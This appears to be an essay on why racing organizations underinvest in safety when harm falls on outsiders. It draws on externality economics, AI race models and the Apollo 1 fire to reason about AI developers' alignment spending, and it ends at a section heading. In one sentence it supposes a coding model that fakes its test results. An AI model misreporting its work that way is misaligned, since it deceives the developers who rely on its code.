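# Who Bears the Harm: Safety Spending in Technology Races and What It Suggests for AI Misalignment

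## What does it mean for a racer to bear the harm it causes?

A technology race is a contest to build something before rivals do, with a large prize for finishing first. The United States raced to build the atomic bomb, at first against Germany, and later raced the Soviet Union to the Moon. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, are in a race now. Racers often work with dangerous machinery or materials, and precautions take money and time that could have gone into finishing sooner. Some racers have still taken great care, while others have taken very little.

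One explanation is that an organization in a race will spend on safety where a failure would hurt its own crews, missions or reputation, and will neglect safety where the harm would fall on outsiders who cannot hold it accountable. NASA's care for the Apollo astronauts seems to fit. So does the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State, which released radioactive iodine over downwind families, who learned of it decades later. These two cases illustrate the claim but are far from proving it.

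Harm is internalized when it falls on the organization that caused it, through its people, mission, money or standing, and externalized when it falls on outsiders who have no way to make the organization bear it. Most accidents produce some of both, so each can be described by its share of harm borne, the fraction of the total that the responsible organization suffers. If a failure does $100 million of damage and $20 million of that falls on the organization, the share is one fifth. If the claim is right, two dangers of equal size that cost the same to reduce will get unequal attention when the shares differ.

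Racing can also reduce safety regardless of who suffers. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain that a company that cuts its testing improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives the rivals a reason to cut testing too. This contest effect should reduce precautions for crews and strangers alike, whereas the claim about shares concerns how differently a racer treats dangers to itself and dangers to others. The contest effect depends on a real advantage in coming first, and Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, acknowledge arguments that late entrants to a market often do better.

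### Costs that land on someone else

In economics, a negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties without compensating them. For example, a factory owner deciding whether to fit a smoke filter compares the filter's price with what the smoke costs the factory (which may be almost nothing), but does not count the neighbors' laundry bills.

The English economist Arthur Pigou described the general case in *The Economics of Welfare*: someone performing a paid service for a customer incidentally does a "disservice" to other people, who have no practical way to enforce compensation. The harms he listed from factory smoke included damaged buildings and vegetables, extra washing and extra artificial light. A better contract between seller and customer cannot fix a harm to someone outside it, so Pigou argued that the state could tax or restrain the activity.

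Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that preventing such harm also causes harm. Stopping a confectioner's machinery from disturbing the doctor next door, for example, harms the confectioner. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle on the same use of resources whichever of them the law favored. A farmer who stands to lose $3 of crops to a rancher's third steer will pay up to $3 to keep it away, and a rancher who turns down that $3 bears the same cost as one who owes $3 in damages. But bargaining is often expensive, and Coase thought government regulation was more likely to help when many people are involved, as with smoke.

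Coase's argument applies fairly directly to astronauts and downwind families. An astronaut deals with the employer face to face, knows a good deal about the hazard and can refuse to fly. A family near a secret plant does not know there is anything to bargain about, and thousands of such families would have to find one another before they could make an offer. Whether a harm is external therefore depends partly on whom it affects. The same dose of radiation can be an internal cost when it strikes an engineer the program cannot replace and an external one when it strikes a farmer.

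His point about the two sides of harm also implies that low spending to protect outsiders is not necessarily neglect. If a filter costs more than all the damage the smoke does, leaving it off may be the right decision for everyone taken together. Showing neglect requires some estimate of how large the danger was and how much it would have cost to reduce it.

### Four ways harm comes back

An organization can bear the harm it causes through injured staff, failed missions, legal payments and lost reputation, but each of these channels can be blocked.

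An organization that injures its own people loses their skill and may have trouble recruiting others. How much it loses depends on how much it needs or values them. A test pilot with ten years of training is hard to replace, while a foreman may be able to replace a laborer the next morning. An illness that appears twenty years after a worker has left does little harm to the old employer unless a court intervenes. Someone can therefore be on the payroll without being an insider in the sense that matters here. Pigou described a version of this problem in the factory work of women shortly before and after childbirth, which he considered the crowning example of a private gain that exceeds the social one. The employer got the labor, and the damage, in his view, fell on the children's health.

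The mission channel is probably the most dependable of the four because it works without courts or public pressure. An exploding rocket ends the flight, so engineers who want the flight to succeed already want much of what makes it safe. But the channel covers only harms that come with failure. A plant can poison the valley with its chimney smoke and still fulfill its mission by meeting its production quota every month.

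Legal liability exists partly to make injurers bear harm that would otherwise fall on others. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the courts. In the simplest model, both rules lead to the right amount of care. An organization that must pay for all the harm it causes will minimize the cost of care plus expected damages, which is also the total society wants to minimize. Under negligence, an organization will take just enough care to escape liability, but it will do too much of the dangerous activity because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen when everyone is careful. Shavell notes that the same problem affects any conduct that courts would find hard to include in the standard, such as research and development.

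The simple model assumes a victim who sues and a defendant who can pay. But victims often cannot tell who hurt them. If cancers appear in an area that a firm has polluted, the firm owes damages only for the cancers it caused, and other carcinogens may have caused some of them. Courts can make up for injurers who escape liability by raising the damages for those who don't. If only one in four has to pay, fourfold damages restore the incentive. That remedy does nothing when nobody sues. Shavell gives the example of a harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer takes a precaution costing a hundredth as much as the harm. If a lawsuit would cost more than the harm, no victim sues, so the injurer has no legal reason to take the precaution.

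A defendant's assets also limit how much harm it can be made to bear. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. A company with $1 billion in assets that does $10 billion of damage can lose at most $1 billion, so the law can make it bear no more than a tenth of the harm. Shavell regards the problem as substantial because individuals and firms often cause harm well beyond their assets.

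A bad reputation hurts an organization when people can take their business, votes or labor elsewhere. Shavell points out that customers with perfect knowledge of a product's risks would pay less for a dangerous one, which would give its maker the right incentive even without liability law. But few customers know that much. Askell and colleagues observe that buyers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software and will have similar trouble with complex machine learning systems. Strangers harmed by a product they never bought have no purchase to withhold. They can damage the organization's reputation only if somebody discovers the harm, which secrecy can prevent, then traces it to its source and persuades people whose opinion the organization needs.

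The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same reasoning to AI companies: private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits and bad publicity work worst for such harms, and the other two channels may not make a company bear them at all.

Direct regulation orders a precaution, such as a filter on a factory, and punishes disobedience, but it does not make the company bear the harm it causes. Regulation can therefore protect outsiders even when the company is too poor to compensate them, which is one reason Shavell lists it among the answers to the judgment-proof problem. Since the public may be well protected only because regulators enforce the rules, an account of why an organization spent on safety has to separate what it chose from what the law required.

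### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending here means money, staff, computing power or schedule time given up to make failures rarer or milder. English law has a similarly broad notion. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith interpreted a duty to take safety measures so far as "reasonably practicable". He held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

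This breadth is necessary because safety budgets alone are misleading. They don't include delay, which may be the most expensive precaution in a race. One company might spend 5% of its budget on a safety department whose advice never delays a product, while a rival with a much smaller department postpones a launch by three months to fix a fault. Their accounts would make the first company look more careful. Askell and colleagues also count costs that would appear only as lower performance or lost revenue, such as those of limiting a self-driving car's speed or declining to build a facial recognition product.

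Safety budgets can also overstate how much an organization sacrificed for safety. Much of what makes a rocket safe also makes it work, so an accountant could list the same valve under safety or propulsion. Some spending comes after an accident and repairs damage that earlier spending would have prevented. A large budget may also reflect a large hazard. A better measure is what an organization gave up that it could have used to go faster, compared with the harm it had reason to expect. We can't measure this precisely for a program of the 1940s or the 1960s, but the historical record often shows whether managers accepted a delay and whom they meant to protect.

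### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would come from a single organization that endangered two groups during the same race. Both groups would face the same managers, deadline and rivals, and the main difference would be how much the organization itself suffered when each group was harmed. Comparing NASA with Hanford is less informative because the two programs had different missions in different decades, and NASA worked largely in public while Hanford worked in secret. It is more informative to ask whether NASA protected people on the ground as carefully as it protected its crews, and whether Hanford protected its workers better than its neighbors.

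Even then, some comparisons are useless because a single precaution protects both customers and outsiders. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that threatened pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Repairing the brakes to protect customers also protects pedestrians. A fair test needs a danger to outsiders that takes a separate effort to reduce. It also needs managers who knew of the danger, since ignorance can look like indifference in the record.

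Two kinds of finding would count against the claim. The first is a racer that neglected crews it plainly depended on. A defender could always reply that the organization must not have valued a crew it neglected. To rule out this reply in advance, the evidence of how much the organization needed its crew has to come from somewhere other than its safety record, such as the cost of training replacements or the publicity a death would bring. The second is a racer that spent heavily to protect outsiders when no law, lawsuit or scandal pushed it to. This is quite possible. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers for most of their analysis, but they say they do not find this assumption plausible, because companies consist of people who care what their products do to others.

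They also ask why competing drug companies do not race one another to the bottom on safety, even though getting to market quickly is valuable. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have made drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures than companies in newer industries do. This interpretation fits the claim, but they allow for other explanations, and the industries differ in many other ways.

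### The choice facing AI developers

The question matters in practice because frontier developers have to make this kind of choice about misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals, or use of means, that its developer did not intend. Alignment research, the work of making systems pursue what their developers intend and checking that they do, competes for resources with the work of making systems more capable. A chip running an alignment experiment can't train the next model at the same time, and a developer that uses AI systems as researchers has to divide their time between alignment and capabilities.

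Developers will decide on that division while they compete. Bengio and colleagues note that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Askell and colleagues raised both concerns in 2019, but added that a failure affecting a large part of the population is not wholly external if it also affects the company or its customers, although the company may still give it too little weight.

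How far developers can be left to make the choice themselves therefore depends on who would bear the harm from misalignment. A coding model that fakes its test results harms the developer that relies on its code, but a model that harms people who never dealt with the developer may affect the developer very little. A developer that behaved as the claim predicts would use its chips and AI researchers to fix the first problem and leave the second for later.

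## How do the share of harm borne and the race together set safety spending?

In Shavell's simple model, an organization minimizes the cost of care plus expected damages. To fit a technology race, the model must also allow for the developer bearing only part of the harm, and for care reducing its chance of winning as well as costing money.

### One developer without rivals

Suppose a developer spends x on safety. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does total harm H. The developer bears the share s of that harm, so it wants to minimize

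x + p(x)·s·H.

A convenient formula for the chance of an accident is p(x) = p0·e^(−kx), where x is the developer's safety spending, p0 is the chance if it spends nothing, and k measures how well the spending works. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so earlier dollars reduce it more than later ones.

The developer should keep spending as long as another dollar saves it more than a dollar of expected harm. That stops being true at

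x* = ln(k·p0·s·H)/k,

which leaves a risk of 1/(k·s·H). If the logarithm is negative, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the developer spends nothing. This can be the right choice for everyone, as Coase's argument implies, but only if it would also be the choice of a developer that bore all the harm.

In an illustration with invented numbers, an accident would do $1,000 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening without precautions. With k at 0.05 per $ million, each million spent on safety removes about 5% of the remaining risk. A developer that bears all the harm spends $32.2 million and cuts the risk to 2%. One that bears half spends $18.3 million and cuts it to 4%. One that bears a fifth spends nothing, because its first million would reduce its expected loss by only about a million.

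The risk left after safety spending is inversely proportional to the share of the harm borne, so a developer bearing 1% of the harm leaves 100 times the risk of one bearing it all, as long as it still spends something. Their spending differs much less. If the accident would do $100 billion of harm, with everything else as before, the developer bearing 1% spends $32.2 million and leaves a 2% chance of disaster, while the one bearing everything spends $124.3 million and leaves a 0.02% chance. The first budget is about a quarter of the second, so an outsider comparing only the budgets would badly underestimate the difference in danger.

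### Adding a race

Now suppose there is a prize of $300 million for finishing first, and each $ million of safety spending lowers the developer's chance of winning it by 0.005. The lost chance is worth $1.5 million, so a million dollars of safety really costs the developer $2.5 million. Spending becomes

x* = ln(k·p0·s·H/2.5)/k.

| Share of harm borne | Spending without a race | Risk left | Spending in the race | Risk left |
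|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32.2 million | 2% | $13.9 million | 5% |
| 0.5 | $18.3 million | 4% | nothing | 10% |
| 0.2 | nothing | 10% | nothing | 10% |

A racing developer that bears all the harm it does spends less on safety than a developer outside the race that bears only half. In this example, entering the race lowers spending as much as cutting the share of harm borne from 1 to 0.4 would. Getting the racer back to $32.2 million would require charging it 2.5 times the harm it does.

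Charging that much can be reasonable because most of what a racer loses by slowing down is a rival's gain. The lost chance of the prize is a loss to the racer but not to society, unless the delay itself hurts society or it matters to everyone else who wins. The contest effect therefore also comes from a gap between private and social cost, but this gap concerns the prize and would exist even if the racer bore all the harm.

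There is no single correct way to split the danger between the race and the harm the developer doesn't bear, because each increases the other's effect. The racing developer that bears half the harm leaves a 10% risk. Ending the race would lower the risk to 4%, and making the developer bear all the harm would then lower it to 2%. In the opposite order, bearing all the harm would lower the risk to 5%, and ending the race would then lower it to 2%. The race therefore accounts for six of the eight percentage points if it ends first, and three if it ends second.

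The example leaves out that rivals respond to one another, that an accident may destroy the prize, and that the worst accidents may harm every racer. Economists and AI researchers have built models with these features, mostly with AI in mind.

### When disaster ruins every team

If a disaster would strike all racers at once (a shared hazard), each has a strong personal reason to avoid it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed in *Racing to the Precipice* that this reason may not be enough to make them spend adequately on safety.

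"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as planned. If the AI fails, every team gets zero. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is worth zero to it, the same as a failed AI.

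Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth e times the safety level. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e·n). If that figure exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance.

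All of this danger comes from the race. At full enmity, a losing team gets nothing whether or not the winner's AI works, so the winner bears all the harm that its lack of care does to the teams, and its share of harm borne is 1 if we count only that harm. Safety also costs no money in this model. The teams would do best collectively if they all chose full safety, and they choose less only because safety sets them back in the race.

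In the model, more information usually raises the risk of disaster. With the same values of μ and e, telling the teams their own capabilities or everyone's raises the chance of disaster to about 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When capabilities are public, the leading team is only as cautious as it can be while staying ahead. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes large risks when the second team is close behind.

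Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used this version in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a change in the prize. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit that AI brings them. Without a pledge, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If all firms pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own profits, losing is half as bad for them, and the leader's safety level rises to 0.6. If they consider the donations worthless, the pledge has no effect. The pledge doesn't change how bad a disaster would be, so safety improves only because losing the race matters less. The improvement also depends on the winner keeping its promise, which may be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

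These two models treat safety as a position on a scale. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead modeled safety as spending. Each player buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a player's chance of winning, and more safety lowers its chance of causing a disaster. After a disaster, nobody collects the prize and each player pays a further cost, which corresponds to s·H in the accident model. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and checked their findings at many settings, but did not prove them in general.

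Putting the developer who bears the most harm ahead does not always make a race safer. They modeled two players, one with more to lose from a disaster than the other, and subsidized the computing power of one or the other. In many of the cases they tried, the race was safer when the subsidy went to the player with less to lose. Subsidizing the more careful player, the one with more to lose, pressures its rival to cut safety, and the careful player may not be able to make up for this. Subsidizing the less careful player gives it a lead and so less reason to cut safety, while the careful one is unlikely to cut much safety to catch up. However, a large enough subsidy to either player can make disaster very unlikely, because the other can no longer compete.

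### Whether a worse disaster slows the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further than Armstrong and his coauthors and argues that the size of a shared disaster may have no effect on when racers act. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. The one that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and it wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both players suffer ruin worth D. In the strictest version of the race, the follower gets nothing from a success:

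leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player therefore prefers leading whenever V exceeds I/π, regardless of D. A player that considered only whether deployment was worthwhile would wait until V reached (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because a player in that range deploys even though it expects a net loss.

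For example, with I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, a racer deploys once the prize is worth 12.5, although deployment has a negative expected value until the prize is worth 37.5. For the two players together, the threshold is 62.5, because a disaster inflicts a loss of D on each. A larger D raises the thresholds of 37.5 and 62.5 but doesn't change the 12.5 at which a racer deploys.

This can get worse when a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. By its estimate, waiting adds ten percentage points to the risk of ruin, so fear of disaster gives it a reason to deploy sooner, and that reason grows with D. With the numbers above, its threshold falls to zero.

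Tan finds that a penalty of 2D on whoever deploys an unsafe system would restore the joint threshold, because the follower would not share the penalty. He concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, but a smaller penalty would still help. Sharing the prize would also work. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would delay deployment until the prize reached 62.5.

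I think the cancellation is easy to over-read, because it depends on what a developer expects to happen if it waits.

 

In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at once with the same chance of failure, so waiting does not improve safety. If the rival would wait too, the danger would fall for both and D would matter again. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival is accelerating.

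*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other during a race. Each chooses how fast to advance, up to a top speed of 1, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

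In the simplest case, the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth two firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety, it isn't worth avoiding, and only racing is an equilibrium. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is not an equilibrium, because a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two values, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. The firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, because the result depends on how the other responds.

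With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.3 produces a race. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard rules out perpetual racing. Danger restrains these firms because a leader that pauses reduces it, whereas in Tan's model a player that holds back only leaves the decision to its rival.

Restraint can fail here too if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because the leader may find waiting too expensive. Secrecy can also make pacing impossible at intermediate hazards. When firms can hide new models for some time before deploying them, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh assume that disaster hurts firms only through lost profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into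 account, as the claim about shares would suggest.

### Two rivals or many?

The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that the danger can be greatest with two competitors. In his model, players decide how tightly to restrict a technology that might destroy them all. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any stricter player can loosen its restrictions to match without adding risk, so all of them end up with equally loose restrictions. The player that most wants to win determines how strict they can all stay.

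If a small edge is likely enough to decide the winner, all players drop all restrictions, even when each cares far more about surviving than about winning. Adding rivals can help because a player that is slightly more reckless than the others is then less likely to change who wins, but still exposes itself to all the extra risk it creates.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spreading the industry's fixed resources over more firms shifts more of the total to speed and raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda gave an explanation much like Tan's to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said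 a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

If an industry has fewer firms than the critical number, giving each firm more resources lowers the risk, although AGI arrives sooner. If it has more, the extra resources raise the risk. A policy that limits computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that commitments can help. If a firm convincingly promises to move more cautiously, its competitors have a reason to slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris.

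These results show that the right number of AI companies depends on details such as whether one careless firm can endanger everyone by itself, and whether a newcomer brings its own resources or takes them from existing firms. They don't settle what that number is. Armstrong and his coauthors generally found that having more teams increased the danger, but there were exceptions when each team knew only its own capability.

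### Splitting the risk between the contest and unborne harm

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the two forces. Gan models a "takeoff" that begins when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what fraction of its computing power to put into capability research. Five percent always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

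Danger comes both from having powerful models and from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up over time. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore leaves more time for safety research, but it also means more months with dangerous systems. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. At the contest strength Gan uses, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

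Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept the delay. (A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.) Three labs acting together require a reduction of 0.0025, which just compensates them for getting their profits a month later. A lab in the race requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 again compensates for later profits, another 0.005 is needed because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the contest between labs.

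The effects on speed and risk are large. The table compares the race, the race with each force removed in turn, and a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs in their joint interest. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the third row.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
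| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, its removal accounts for 91% of that reduction, and removing the hazard externality accounts for the other 9%. If he removes the externality first, it accounts for 61% and the contest for 39%. On average across the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% and the externality for 35%.

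The order matters for the same reason as in the accident example. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every private benefit of speed, including the benefit of beating its rivals, were three times as large. Neither the uncounted harm nor the rivalry comes close to producing the full race alone.

The split also depends on how dangerous takeoff is. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality explains the larger share. If the chance is only about 12%, the contest explains nothing, because impatience for profits and the hazard externality are enough by themselves to make labs put half their computing power into research.

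Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The contest's large share of the 0.083 is therefore mostly a result of how he set up the calculation. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast at that level of danger, but it isn't evidence that they do.

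The other important limitation is that Gan counts only the labs' losses. Both the race and the common rule leave out harm to everyone else, so the 69-month takeoff is what the three labs would choose if they acted as one company. The public might well want a slower one. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do nine times as much harm to the rest of the world as to the three labs combined. Each lab would then bear a thirtieth of the total harm, and a merger of all three would still bear only a tenth. Counting the outside harm would probably increase the share that Gan's split attributes to harm a lab doesn't bear.

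Some of his other results depend less on the exact split. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. More safety research helps, but the labs offset some of the benefit by doing more capability research. When every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, they put 75% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. This is why Gan doubts that audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, would slow the race.

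He also describes a case that would remove both forces, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together. Each would then weigh the whole of the labs' shared risk, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

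### What the models support

In the accident model, a developer that bears more of the harm never spends less on safety, and usually spends more. The race models add the condition that the harm must depend on what the developer itself does. A company whose rocket may explode can reduce its own losses by building a better rocket. But waiting can't save a company that expects a rival to cause the same catastrophe next month, so bearing the harm gives it little private incentive to wait.

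Bearing the harm also doesn't guarantee that a racer will spend enough on safety. Under a shared hazard, each racer bears its own losses but not those of its rivals or of people outside the race, and the prize can outweigh even harm that a racer bears in full. The amount that would be enough for society could be large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's catastrophic risks was justified in most of the scenarios he considered, without giving any weight to future generations. Nothing in the race models would lead competing firms to spend that much unprompted.

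The accident model also shows why comparing two groups endangered by one organization is a good test. Suppose an organization creates two dangers that each threaten $100 billion of harm and respond equally well to spending, with the other numbers as before. It bears all the harm from the first and a tenth of the harm from the second. Without a race, it leaves risks of 0.02% and 0.2%. The race from the earlier example multiplies both by two and a half, to 0.05% and 0.5%. The second danger is still ten times as likely as the first, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shares.

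That comparison doesn't help when the pressure to win is strong enough to push spending on both dangers to zero. A program may have neglected both its own crew and its neighbors because it badly wanted to win. Historians would need separate evidence of how much the program stood to gain from speed before counting such a case for or against the claim.

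## How did Apollo treat danger to its crews and danger to Earth?

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing Americans on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo, the NASA program that achieved it, endangered two groups. Its crews could burn, suffocate or drown. Everyone else faced the remote possibility that the crews would bring back lunar microbes to which nothing on Earth had any resistance. Apollo therefore lets us compare how one organization, during one race, treated danger to its crews and danger to everyone else.

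### The fire on the launch pad

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee sat in a sealed Apollo spacecraft on top of its rocket in Florida, rehearsing a launch planned for the following month. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for flight. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc near the floor. It burned for about 25 seconds before using up the oxygen, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). Its toxic gases killed all three men. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to take off, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. Workers outside needed about five minutes to remove it.

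The Apollo 204 Review Board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" in its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*. Nobody responsible for the test had classed it as hazardous beforehand. There was no procedure for a fire inside the cabin, and no fire, rescue or medical team stood by. North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had delivered it with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished.

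Specialists had warned of such fires. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, describes two warnings from 1964. Emmanuel Roth, in a review for NASA, wrote that most fabrics would burn violently in the spacecraft's oxygen. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American itself, wrote that the hazard was "especially great on the launching pad". Oxygen fires then broke out at several American test facilities. According to American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery*, Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, the spacecraft program manager, in September 1966 that a fire could happen on the ground.

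NASA had accepted some of these hazards to avoid others. A quick-opening hatch might have opened by accident in space, and Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 after the hatch of his Mercury capsule blew off too early. Shea and his colleagues had compared pure oxygen with a mixture of gases in 1965 and judged pure oxygen simpler, lighter and safer, but most of the studies they used were about fires in space. These were decisions about crew safety, even though they turned out badly.

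The race also played a part. After the fire, James Webb, who ran NASA, told the Senate committee that the redesigned spacecraft used some knowledge NASA already had in January 1967. He said NASA could not have used it then "without major change in the whole schedule". The astronauts had also asked for a new hatch, although mainly to make it easier to leave the spacecraft and do spacewalks, but NASA had put it off until a later model.

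But schedule pressure can't easily explain why no fire crew was at the pad, since one would have cost very little. The Senate committee blamed complacency after years of flying and testing with pure oxygen. The Board thought the Apollo team had been so absorbed in the difficult problems of space travel that it neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". Frank Borman, the astronaut on the Board, said of the failure to consider a fire on the ground, "I guess you could call it negligence", according to a hearing transcript from NASA.

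The Apollo 1 fire is a problem for the claim that racers protect the people they depend on. NASA depended on its astronauts, who had years of training and were among the most famous people in the country, yet it left three of them in a cabin they couldn't escape. The accident model assumes that an organization knows how likely an accident is and how much a precaution would help. Bearing the harm gives managers a reason to look for dangers, but NASA's managers still had not recognized how dangerous the test was.

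### What NASA gave up afterward

NASA's response to the deaths delayed the program and raised its cost. In January 1968 the Senate committee expected the first crewed Apollo flight to be 17 or 18 months late. It flew that October, almost 20 months after the original date. NASA's estimate of the program's total cost rose by $472 million, or about 2%, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion. Most of the increase came from stretching out the schedule.

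North American replaced the two-part hatch with a single one that opened outward in five seconds. Engineers ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials to find cloth and plastics that would not burn easily. They filled the cabin with a nitrogen-oxygen mixture on the ground and gradually changed it to pure oxygen after launch. Crews got emergency oxygen masks, and launch workers got fire equipment and rescue training. NASA created a flight safety office outside the flight program, so the people reviewing a design no longer answered to the managers trying to launch the spacecraft.

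The delay probably set NASA back by less than 20 months. The lunar lander, the Saturn V rocket and several other parts of Apollo were also behind schedule and could catch up during the pause. A cosmonaut's death in April 1967 also interrupted the Soviet program. NASA could therefore slow down without falling as far behind as its managers might have feared before the fire.

Lawsuits accounted for very little of the cost. The three widows sued North American and settled in 1972 for a total of $650,000, less than a seven-hundredth of the increase in Apollo's budget. North American also agreed not to charge for changes resulting from the fire, and it earned no incentive fee on the burned spacecraft. NASA bore the harm mainly through the interrupted mission and through Congress, which held months of hearings and could have cut its funds. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy wrote that landing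 after 1969 would be no disaster if safety required the delay.

### Keeping lunar microbes in

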